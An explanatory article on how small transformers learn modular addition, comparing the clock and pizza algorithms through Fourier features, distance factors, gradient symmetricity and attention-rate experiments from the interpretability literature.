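# Why Fourier theory does not predict whether transformers learn the clock or the pizza algorithm for modular addition

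## Modular addition, circular embeddings and the question

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus p. On a clock face p is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, the remainder when 10 + 3 = 13 is divided by 12. The task is to take two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and return the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

Small neural networks can learn modular addition perfectly, and it has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a trained network's procedure from its weights and internal activity. In 2023 researchers described two procedures that such networks appear to learn for this task, the clock algorithm and the pizza algorithm. Both start by representing the numbers as points on circles. Researchers have good explanations for why the circles appear, but it is much less clear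 why a network uses one procedure rather than the other, or even whether the two differ as much as their names suggest.

### The task and the network

Each input can take p values, so there are p² possible pairs, few enough to list. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used p = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs. They trained each network on a random 80 percent of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

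The network receives the numbers as bare symbols. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Grokking* that it has no access to decimal notation and can learn about a symbol only from the equations that contain it. For such a network, addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 are the same task with the symbols renamed. Any circle inside a trained network therefore comes from training.

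Most of the networks in question are single-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their computation has four steps.

1. Embedding. A lookup table assigns each number a a vector E_a, a list of 128 adjustable values in Zhong and colleagues' default set-up. The network adds a second vector that marks whether the number came first or second.
2. Attention. Four attention heads bring the two inputs together. Each head gives every position a share, multiplies a transformed copy of that position's vector by the share, and adds up the results. In ordinary attention the head computes the shares from the vectors themselves, so the shares change with a and b. This lets attention multiply something that depends on one input by something that depends on the other. Under uniform attention, where the experimenter fixes the shares to be equal, the step can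 only add.
3. ReLU layer. Each of 512 neurons forms a weighted sum of the values it receives, plus a constant. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The ReLU function then replaces negative pre-activations with zero and leaves positive ones alone.
4. Output scores. A final set of weights turns the neurons' activity into p scores, one for each candidate answer c. These scores are the logits, and the candidate with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

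Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss, a measure of error that falls as the correct answer's logit rises relative to the others. Most of the experiments also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so weights stay large only where they keep the loss down.

### Fourier features and circles

A Fourier feature is a sine or cosine wave over the numbers 0 to p − 1 that completes a whole number of cycles k, called its frequency. The wave advances by an angle w_k = 2πk/p from each number to the next. The values cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so an embedding that contains both waves places the number a on a circle at the angle w_k a. This is called a circular embedding.

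For p = 59 and k = 1, consecutive numbers sit 6.1 degrees apart and the circle looks like a clock face with 59 marks. Other frequencies use the same 59 positions in a different order. One of the networks that Zhong and colleagues examined had a circle with k = 17, where adding 1 moves 103.7 degrees around the circle. Seven of these steps go around twice and end 6.1 degrees past the start, so the neighbors of 0 are 7 and 52. Frequencies k and p − k give the same circle traversed in opposite directions, which leaves 29 distinct circles for p = 59.

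Circles suit the task because adding a fixed number c rotates every point by the same angle, w_k c. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states this as the lemma that a shift multiplies each Fourier coordinate by a constant. A network can therefore represent the whole p × p addition table with a few shared waves instead of storing each entry separately.

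*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies for the circular structure and calls it a robust regularity, but it has exceptions. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if the main directions of variation in its embedding were almost pure waves, and just 34 percent of their one-layer transformers met that standard. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves and still reached perfect accuracy. The comparison between clock and pizza concerns the circular networks.

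A single circle is enough in principle but leaves very little room for error. Suppose a network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the correct answer. On the k = 17 circle, the correct answer scores 1, and the candidates 7 above and 7 below it score 0.994. Zhong and colleagues' network also had circles with k = 3 and k = 44, where those two candidates score −0.62 and 0.19. Summed over the three circles, the correct answer scores 3 and those two candidates score 0.56. The highest-scoring wrong candidates are now the ones 20 away, with 1.94, so the correct answer's margin has grown from 0.006 to 1.06. The margin grows because the three cosines all peak at the correct answer but differ nearly everywhere else. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, note that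 single-frequency solutions exist, but that training rarely finds them because their margin over wrong answers is so small.

### The single-frequency neuron

Much of the later argument turns on what one neuron in the ReLU layer receives. In the simplest model its pre-activation is the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one for each input:

cos(w_k a + φ_L) + cos(w_k b + φ_R)

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down this form for a two-layer network without attention. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, call a neuron that fits it a simple neuron, though "single-frequency neuron" is more descriptive. The two offsets φ_L and φ_R are the neuron's phases. They come from the weights leading into the neuron, since any weighted sum of cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) is a shifted cosine. Each phase sets the point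 on the circle where the neuron responds most strongly to the corresponding input.

The phase difference, φ_L − φ_R, strongly affects which pairs of inputs activate the neuron. For example, with p = 59 and k = 1, the pairs (5, 5) and (20, 49) both have the answer 10, since 20 + 49 = 69 = 59 + 10. But the two inputs in the first pair are at the same point on the circle, while 20 and 49 are almost opposite each other. The table gives the pre-activations of two neurons with different phases.

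| Phases of the neuron | Inputs 5 and 5 | Inputs 20 and 49 |
|---|---|---|
| φ_L = 0°, φ_R = 0° | 1.72 | −0.05 |
| φ_L = −90°, φ_R = 90° | 0 | 1.72 |

After the ReLU, the first neuron is active only for the close pair and the second only for the distant pair. A standard trigonometric identity shows why. It turns the pre-activation into a product:

2 · cos((w_k(a − b) + φ_L − φ_R)/2) · cos((w_k(a + b) + φ_L + φ_R)/2)

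The second factor depends on the sum a + b, which the network must compute. The first depends on the distance between the inputs, shifted by the phase difference. If the two phases are equal within every neuron of a given frequency, those neurons all respond weakly to pairs that lie on opposite sides of that circle. If the phase difference varies from neuron to neuron, each pair gets a strong response from some of the neurons.

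### The first transformer taken apart

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) made modular addition a standard case with *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs. Each input was two numbers followed by an equals sign, and they read the answer off at the equals sign.

Nanda and colleagues started from grokking, a form of delayed learning that Power and colleagues first reported and named. The network soon answers every training pair correctly but fails on pairs it was not trained on. Its accuracy on those new pairs rises only much later, often abruptly. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, this rise came after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

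They found Fourier features at every stage of the finished network. The embedding had sizable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. According to their reconstruction, the attention and ReLU layers combine the waves for a and b into the sine and cosine of w_k(a + b). The output weights then compare the result with each candidate answer c, giving it a logit made up of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) terms. Two of the four attention heads helped with the multiplication needed to combine the waves, because their attention weights were also waves in a and b. The other two mainly amplified the embedding.

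Several tests supported the account. A weighted sum of five cosine terms, one per frequency, reproduced 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, whereas deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well described by waves of one frequency and their products. Four further runs from different random starting weights gave the same kind of solution, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies, so the type of feature was predictable but the particular frequencies were not.

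Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The Fourier mechanism then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while the test results barely changed. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the last phase, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of this kind of measurement. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularization, but Gromov obtained grokking with plain gradient descent and no regularization, in a simpler network with a different loss.

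### Same circles, different combination

Nanda and colleagues describe how the network represents each number and how it combines two representations into an answer. Zhong and colleagues, who named the clock algorithm, found that networks can represent numbers in similar ways but combine them differently. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with uniform attention. Both learned circular embeddings and solved the task, but the logit of the correct answer depended clearly on the distance between a and b only in the uniform-attention network. They concluded that the network with ordinary attention adds the two angles, as in the clock algorithm, while the uniform-attention network averages the two points and uses the direction of the average to find the answer, which is the pizza algorithm.

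That reading is disputed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analyzed trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind, and argue that both combine the circles in the same way. Other researchers have found that Fourier features alone do not show which algorithm a network has learned. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, restricted most of a transformer's weights to two or three possible values. The networks still grokked and showed a few dominant frequencies, but Li acknowledged as a limitation that there was no conclusive evidence about which algorithm they had learned. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, compared many training methods on modular addition and ran separate checks to rule out the pizza algorithm before concluding that every method that grokked had produced the same algorithm.

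Theoretical work has the same gap. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) explains in detail how a neuron that starts with a random mixture of frequencies ends up with one. The frequencies compete as they grow, and the one with the best initial size and alignment comes to dominate. But the network in the paper adds the two embeddings before they reach any neuron, so every neuron has φ_L = φ_R by construction. The phase difference, which determines how a neuron treats close and distant pairs, therefore cannot vary. Two networks can have the same circular embeddings and perfect accuracy and still appear to combine those embeddings differently, so a theory that explains why the circles form may not explain how the network combines them.

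## How the clock and pizza algorithms compute a sum

The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two input points, and the pizza algorithm averages the points. Averaging needs simpler operations, but it works badly when the inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. The formulas below cover one frequency k, and a network adds up the logits from several frequencies.

### Adding angles: the clock

The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of each input's angle. Write x for the angle w_k a and y for w_k b. The clock algorithm needs the point at the angle x + y, and the angle-addition identities build both of its coordinates from the embedding. The horizontal coordinate, cos(w_k(a + b)), is:

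cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The vertical coordinate, sin(w_k(a + b)), is:

sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For each candidate c, the output weights hold the constants cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c). Multiplying the two coordinates by these constants and adding the results gives the logit:

cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c) = cos(w_k(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock face with k = 1, the numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the position of 1. The logit for 1 is therefore 1, and the logits for its neighbors 0 and 2 are 0.866.

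The four products in the identities are the difficult part because each multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Addition cannot replace them, because a network that only adds produces a result of the form f(a) + g(b), and moving a from 0 to 6 changes that result by the same amount whatever b is. On the 12-hour face, however, this move lowers cos(w_k(a + b)) by 2 when b = 0 and raises it by 2 when b = 6. Ordinary attention can supply the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication. For k = 14 in their network, the ReLU layer's output contained 44.6 times the product of the cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the sines, close to the equal weights the identity requires.

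Multiplication also affects the logit's gradients, which describe how the logit responds to small changes in each embedding. In the clock formula, the gradient for a's point is an arrow of length 1 at the angle w_k(c − b), so it depends on b. The gradient for b's point is an arrow at the angle w_k(c − a). The cosine of the angle between the two arrows is cos(w_k(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues use this in a test called gradient symmetricity, which averages the cosine between the two gradients over a random sample of inputs and candidate answers. A network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings has identical gradients and scores 1.

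### Averaging points: the pizza

The pizza algorithm adds the two points and halves the result. The identity cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2), together with its counterpart for sines, gives the coordinates of the average:

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2) )

The part in large brackets is a direction that depends only on a + b. The number in front depends only on a − b. Its size sets how far the average lies from the center, and a negative sign puts the average on the opposite side. The averages of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the center. The points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called "pizza".

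The direction has half the angle that the clock would compute, so the network still has to double it. Doubling also removes the ambiguity about sides, since two angles 180 degrees apart become equal when doubled. Zhong and colleagues showed how to do this with absolute values. If t stands for w_k(a + b)/2, then |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. Taking the absolute values of the average's two coordinates and subtracting one from the other gives:

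|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · (|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b))

The same operation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The output weights then compare the result with each candidate, as in the clock, and the logit is:

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

This is the clock's logit multiplied by the distance factor, |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|.

The approximation is exact when t is a multiple of 45 degrees. Its largest error is 0.168, at about 20 and 70 degrees and the corresponding points in the other quadrants. A cosine wave with amplitude 0.85 accounts for 99 percent of the variance of |cos t| − |sin t|, so most of the error comes from shrinking every logit by the same proportion. This is harmless because it does not change which logit is highest.

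ReLU neurons can easily compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues' example uses four absolute values, or eight neurons, per circle. A more direct method would measure, for each candidate c, how far the average lies along c's line. This would require a separate absolute value for every candidate, and Zhong and colleagues report that networks do not commonly use this method.

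### An example on a 12-hour face

The table applies both formulas to three pairs of inputs on a 12-hour clock face with k = 1. The lead is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers.

| Inputs | Answer | Distance factor | Lead, clock | Lead, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.966 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 0.259 | 0.134 | 0.035 |
| 9 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.134 | 0 |

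The points for 0 and 1 are neighbors, so their average lies just inside the rim, at 15 degrees. The average of 10 and 3 lies in the same direction but only about a quarter of the way out from the center. The pair (7, 6), which also has the answer 1, averages to a point near the rim at 195 degrees, at the other end of the same line. With absolute values in place of exact cosines, the angle for 0 and 1 is 27.4 degrees instead of 30, which is still closest to the position of 1.

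The points for 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their average is at the center. The same is true of the other five opposite, or antipodal, pairs. These six pairs have six different answers (0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), but the network can't tell them apart from their average. Zhong and colleagues call antipodal pairs the Achilles' heel of the pizza algorithm.

If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the correct answer always has some lead, but it can be very small. With p = 59, 118 of the 3,481 ordered pairs on each circle are as close to opposite as possible. Their distance factor is 0.027, so the correct answer's lead is less than 3 percent of its lead for two identical inputs.

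### Why the distance factor is hard to avoid

Zhong and colleagues proved in Lemma A.1 that the distance factor does not depend on their particular construction. If a weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y keeps its value when x and y are swapped, it equals cos((x − y)/2) times some function of x + y.

The proof takes two steps. Because trading x and y makes no difference, the two cosines must have the same weight, α, and the two sines the same weight, β. The sum identities then turn α(cos x + cos y) + β(sin x + sin y) into:

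cos((x − y)/2) · ( 2α cos((x + y)/2) + 2β sin((x + y)/2) )

If a neuron receives a symmetric combination of the two embeddings at one frequency, an antipodal pair contributes nothing to its pre-activation, whatever the weights are. Zhong and colleagues therefore define the pizza algorithm by the distance factor in its logits rather than by a particular circuit.

The lemma applies to a single weighted sum, however, and a whole layer can be symmetric even if its parts are not. Zhong and colleagues give the example |x| + |y|, which is symmetric but equals x − y wherever x is positive and y is negative. Similarly, neurons with unequal phases φ_L and φ_R can each respond differently to the two inputs while the layer as a whole remains symmetric. The lemma does not cover such a layer, which can avoid the distance factor.

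### Repairing weak pairs with another circle

The simplest remedy for weak pairs is a second frequency. For p = 59 and a − b = 29, the distance factor is 0.027 at k = 1 but 0.999 at k = 2. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between the inputs from almost 180 degrees to almost 360, which puts them close together on the circle. The second circle also has weak pairs. At a − b = 15, the factor is 0.027 at k = 2 but 0.698 at k = 1. With frequencies k and 2k, at least one of the two factors is 0.5 or more for every pair.

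Circles with other frequencies can also compensate when one circle's distance factor is small. In Zhong and colleagues' uniform-attention network, inputs that differ by 26 have a distance factor of only 0.027 on the circle with k = 17, but 0.530 and 0.339 on the circles with k = 3 and 44. This works best when p is prime. On a 12-hour face, the circle with k = 2 has only six positions, so 0 and 6 share one.

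The same network contained a more specialized remedy. Each of its three main circles had a weaker partner with twice the frequency, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. On the partner circle, the average of the two inputs is:

cos(w_k(a − b)) · ( cos(w_k(a + b)), sin(w_k(a + b)) )

The direction already has the full angle w_k(a + b), so the network needs no absolute values. It compares the average directly with the main circle's position for c and reverses the sign:

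−cos(w_k(a − b)) · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

If the inputs are nearly opposite on the main circle, cos(w_k(a − b)) is close to −1, and the partner raises the correct logit by almost its full strength. If the inputs are close together, the partner lowers the correct logit, but the main circle already makes that logit large. If the partner has half the strength of the main circle, for example, the combined factor is |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| − ½ cos(w_k(a − b)), which stays between 0.5 and 0.75, whereas the distance factor alone ranges from 0 to 1.

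When Zhong and colleagues isolated the partner circles, this formula explained between 97 and 98 percent of the variance in the logits. But the partners contributed little to the finished network, where the three main circles alone reached 99.7 percent accuracy and the three partners alone reached 16.7 percent. The partners seem to matter more earlier in training. In a network with uniform attention trained for 600 passes through its data, removing a partner circle cut accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the partners form early to compensate for weak pairs and that weight decay later reduces their role.

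### How a ReLU layer doubles an angle

Eight neurons per circle are enough to double an angle, but trained networks use many more. Zhong and colleagues analyzed one network without attention that used 44 neurons for a single circle. They computed the neurons' combined output for every angle t and found that it closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), a wave at twice the angle. This confirmed that the layer doubles angles, but it did not explain how 44 irregular-looking sets of weights produce that result.

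Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, supplied the explanation. They trained one-layer transformers with uniform attention and 512 neurons on p = 59, and studied one of them in detail. In such a network a neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, so its pre-activation is proportional to:

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)

Yip and colleagues found that most neurons had one dominant frequency, which was the same in their input and output weights. They also found that the phases of neurons sharing a frequency were spread roughly evenly around the circle, and that a neuron's output weights formed the wave cos(w_k c + 2φ), where φ is the phase of its input weights.

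Each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, which doubles the angle. For example, if a neuron responds most strongly when the average of the two inputs lies at 15 degrees, its output weights give the biggest boost to the candidate at 30 degrees. A neuron that responds most strongly at 195 degrees gives its biggest boost at 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees. Averages in opposite directions from the center therefore lead to the same answer.

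A single neuron is imprecise, because it responds to averages anywhere in half of the disc. Adding up many neurons with evenly spread phases removes the imprecision. As their number grows, the sum approaches an integral over all phases:

∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

The distance factor is the same for every neuron of the frequency, so it comes outside the integral. Measuring each phase from the point where the neurons respond most strongly reduces the integral to (2/3) cos(w_k(a + b − c)), where 2/3 is the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2. Multiplying the result by the distance factor gives the pizza logit.

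ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to zero, leaving the absolute value that the pizza algorithm needs. He et al. confirmed this by experiment. They trained a ReLU network on p = 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with |x|, x² or x⁴. It fell to about 4 percent, no better than guessing, with x or x³, which have no part that is the same for x and −x.

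A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it only approximates the integral. Yip and colleagues compare this to estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle, with a width set by its weights and a height equal to the curve's value at its phase. By checking all cases, they found that the error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size for the network's four frequencies.

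They also derived an upper bound on the error that holds for every a, b and c and can be computed in a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons. It uses the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how much each rectangle can differ from the curve. The bounds were between 0.48 and 0.70. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1, so bounds below 1 show that the account captures something real about the weights, but these bounds are about ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighboring regions partly cancel.

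The pattern was common but not universal among the 151 trained networks. In 100 of them, every periodic neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Of those 100, 78 showed a clear doubling of the phase at every main frequency, and 54 passed a test for roughly even spacing. In these 100 networks, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency.

Although the network Yip and colleagues studied in detail had uniform attention, the clock formula fitted its logits better than the pizza formula, explaining 98 percent of the variance against 86 percent. When they kept only the contribution of the |x|/2 part of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99 percent and the clock formula 85 percent.

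They traced the difference to a weaker second wave inside each neuron. In about 84 percent of neurons across their networks, this wave had twice the neuron's main frequency. For k = 22 and p = 59, the doubled frequency is 44, which is equivalent to 15 because the two sum to 59. The x/2 part of ReLU passes the second wave on to the output, where it adds a term proportional to −cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c)). This term has the same formula as the accompanying pizza and likewise reduces the logits' dependence on the distance between a and b. A network can thus average its inputs, as in the pizza algorithm, and still produce logits close to the clock's.

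### Removing the distance factor without attention

Later work shows that a network can remove the distance factor completely while only adding its inputs before the neurons. One way builds on neurons that square their pre-activation instead of applying ReLU. If all the neurons have equal phases, He and colleagues' formula for this case contains the square of the distance factor. Since cos²(x/2) = ½ + ½ cos x, the part of the logit that remains after adding up many phases is proportional to:

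½ cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2b − c))

The last two terms create false peaks at the wrong answers 2a and 2b. For the inputs 5 and 20 with p = 59, the false peaks are at 10 and 40, and the true peak is at 25. He and colleagues proved that if the network uses every frequency equally, each false peak is half as high as the true one, so the network still answers correctly.

Each false term depends on just one of the inputs, so a network can cancel it without any multiplication. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) includes a construction that does exactly this:

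cos(x + y) = ½ [ (cos x + cos y)² − (sin x + sin y)² − (cos 2x + cos 2y) ]

The two squares use sums of embeddings, as in the pizza algorithm, and the last bracket is a sum of embeddings at twice the frequency. The result is exactly the clock's cosine, with no distance factor. Accompanying pizzas correct for that factor only approximately. The construction uses ReLU neurons to approximate each square by straight segments between eight points, with an error of at most 1/49.

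A network can also remove the effect of the distance a − b by varying the phase difference from neuron to neuron. A group of neurons with phase difference φ_L − φ_R has the distance factor |cos((w_k(a − b) + φ_L − φ_R)/2)|. If the phase differences cover the circle evenly, these factors average 2/π for every pair, whatever the distance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the equal-phase arrangement a disc and the varying one a torus.

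Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, proved the corresponding result for ReLU neurons. They assumed that a neuron's two input phases are independent and random, and that its output phase is their sum. The neuron's expected contribution to the logit of c is then (4/3π²) cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is the clock's logit scaled by about 0.135. They also proved that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. Their bound is very loose. For p = 59, it gives no guarantee until the layer has more than half a billion neurons.

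Far fewer neurons are enough in practice. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built such networks for p = 97 without training them, choosing the phases at random and spreading the neurons over all the frequencies. The networks averaged 37 percent accuracy with 64 ReLU neurons, 75 percent with 128 and 98 percent with 256. The layer needs this many because each neuron's average contribution to the correct logit is only 0.28 times the typical random variation around that average.

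Swaroop also trained ReLU networks with separate weights for the two inputs. Their input weights looked more like square waves, which jump between two values, than like cosines. The output phase was still almost exactly the sum of the two input phases. In the untrained networks, replacing the cosines in the input weights with square waves raised accuracy slightly at every width tested, for example from 75 to 80 percent with 128 neurons. This may be why training produces weights that look more like square waves.

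Logits that do not depend on distance are therefore weak evidence that a network multiplies its inputs. The table shows the basic form of each algorithm, with one frequency and no corrections.

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Operation needed | Multiplying one input's waves by the other's | Averaging, then absolute values |
| Logit of c | cos(w_k(a + b − c)) | \|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)\| · cos(w_k(a + b − c)) |
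| Weak inputs | None | Pairs on nearly opposite sides of the circle |
| Gradient symmetry | cos(w_k(a − b)), averaging 0 over all pairs | 1 |

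## The view that architecture decides which algorithm is learned

Attention can perform the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs and the pizza algorithm does not, so Zhong and colleagues suspected that a network's architecture influences which algorithm it learns. They first compared two networks that differ only in their attention, then trained many more, varying the attention strength and network size.

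### The two networks

In Zhong and colleagues' paper, Model A is the network with uniform attention and their example of the pizza algorithm, while Model B is the network with ordinary attention and their example of the clock algorithm. The opening of Section 4 mistakenly swaps the two labels.

Both have a width of 128, meaning they represent each input with 128 values as it passes through the network. The input is only a and b, without the equals sign that Nanda and colleagues used.

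The training is also the same. Each network trains for 20,000 passes through its training pairs, with one weight update per pass. The optimizer, which uses the errors to calculate weight changes, is AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2. These settings shrink every weight by 0.2 percent per step, so a weight that didn't help reduce the loss would halve about every 350 steps. Most runs reached perfect accuracy on the held-out test pairs, and Zhong and colleagues discarded the rest.

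### Gradient symmetricity

Write Q_abc for the logit of candidate c when the inputs are a and b. Over a set S of triples (a, b, c), gradient symmetricity is:

(1/|S|) · Σ sim(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b), summed over the triples in S

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the score lies between −1 and 1. Zhong and colleagues used 100 random triples out of 205,379.

Model A scored 99.37 percent and Model B 33.36 percent. Model A's design does not guarantee such a high score. Its attention step adds the two embeddings, but a skip connection carries the second input around that step and adds it again. The neurons could therefore treat the two inputs differently, but in the trained network they hardly do.

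Model B's score rules out a network that uses only the sum of the embeddings. It is also well above zero, the average score of an ideal clock. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, because the typical sampling error with 100 triples is only about 4 percentage points for a clock with three equally strong circles. Model B may therefore do some adding as well as multiplying. Unequal gradients do not require multiplication, however, since neurons with different phases φ_L and φ_R also produce them.

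### Distance irrelevance

Distance irrelevance tests whether the correct answer's logit depends on how far apart the inputs are. Write L_ab for the correct logit of the pair (a, b). The calculation groups the pairs by their difference d, takes the standard deviation of L within each group, averages over the p groups and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs:

q = [ (1/p) · Σ_d std(L_{i,i+d} over all i) ] / std(L over all pairs)

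In a model that implements the pizza algorithm perfectly, all pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so q is 0. A value near 1 means that the correct logits vary about as much among pairs with the same difference as among pairs in general. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

A score of q means that the difference a − b accounts for at most 1 − q² of the variance in the correct logits, which is 97 percent for Model A and 28 percent for Model B. The share equals this limit if the logits have the same spread at every difference.

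The score is undefined for an ideal clock, because its formula divides zero by zero when all the correct logits are equal. The high score of a real clock network must therefore come from variation that the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues unexpectedly found such variation in Model B, whose correct logits depended on the sum a + b when they examined one circle at a time. They conjecture that the network computes the angle of the sum almost without noise but then compares it imperfectly with the candidates.

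A high distance irrelevance score is good evidence that a network has not learned the pizza algorithm, but not proof that it multiplies its inputs. Sager and colleagues measured distance irrelevance in ReLU networks that have no attention and receive a and b side by side. Every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990, higher than Model B.

Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of the pizza algorithm, and use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out the clock algorithm. In the main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1, so the two metrics rarely conflicted on this point.

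### One circle at a time

Both metrics describe a whole network, in which several circles contribute to each logit. To study the circles separately, Zhong and colleagues used a procedure they call circle isolation, which keeps only two principal components of the embedding and leaves the other weights unchanged. Principal components are the directions in which the 59 embeddings vary most, and in these networks a pair of them usually forms one circle.

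With a single circle, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. Its accuracy depended on the distance between the inputs, a − b, and dropped to zero at certain values, as expected from the distance factor. Model B's accuracy did not vary with a − b.

With the first six principal components, which form three circles, Model B was right on every pair and Model A on 91.4 percent. Model A reaches 99.7 percent with its three main circles and without their partners. One possible reason for the difference is that the first six components include a partner circle, but Zhong and colleagues do not discuss it.

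The most precise evidence comes from comparing Model A's logits with the two formulas. For each isolated circle, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in all 205,379 logits each formula explained. The pizza formula explained 99.2 to 99.3 percent, and the clock formula explained 75.4 to 75.6 percent.

The clock formula's 75 percent is not evidence that Model A is partly a clock, because the two formulas overlap heavily. Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from the pizza formula and found that clock terms alone explained 81 percent of the variance. A pure pizza model would therefore get a similar score on the clock formula, so Model A is identified as a pizza by its 99 percent on the pizza formula.

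Zhong and colleagues report this comparison only for Model A. Their evidence that Model B uses the clock algorithm is less direct. It consists of the unequal gradients, the weak dependence on distance and the network's similarity to the transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered.

### Turning attention down gradually

Models A and B are the two extremes of a range. To study the networks between them, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate, α. Let M be the table of shares that an attention head would ordinarily use, and J a table of the same size filled with ones. The head then uses:

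M' = αM + (1 − α)J

At α = 1 this is ordinary attention. At α = 0 both inputs always have a weight of 1, as in Model A. If a head's ordinary attention weights are 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b, they become 0.95 and 0.55 at α = 0.5, so the ratio between them falls from 9 to about 1.7. The total weight also rises from 1 at α = 1 to 2 at α = 0, though the later layers can compensate by rescaling.

In one set of runs, Zhong and colleagues fixed the width at 128 and drew the attention rate at random between 0 and 1. In another set, they also drew the width at random, between 32 and 512. The number of neurons is four times the width, so it ranged from 128 to 2,048 in that set.

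Networks of width 128 learned the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones. In wider networks, the switch occurred at a higher attention rate, and the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line on a plot of attention rate against width. A wide network can therefore learn the pizza algorithm at an attention rate that would lead a narrow one to learn the clock.

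Zhong and colleagues located the boundary with logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They classified the runs by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98 percent and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. The evidence for the boundary is how few networks lie on the wrong side of it. Its straightness is not evidence in itself, because logistic regression with two variables, in its usual form, always gives a straight boundary.

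The threshold of 0.6 is also fairly generous. By the limit of 1 − q², a network can count as a pizza when distance accounts for just 64 percent of the variance in its correct logits. Elsewhere, Zhong and colleagues give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks. A network that scores 0.5 is therefore in the typical range for clocks but counts as a pizza in the calculation of the boundary.

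Zhong and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smoother function, and in other runs where they added an equals sign to the input.

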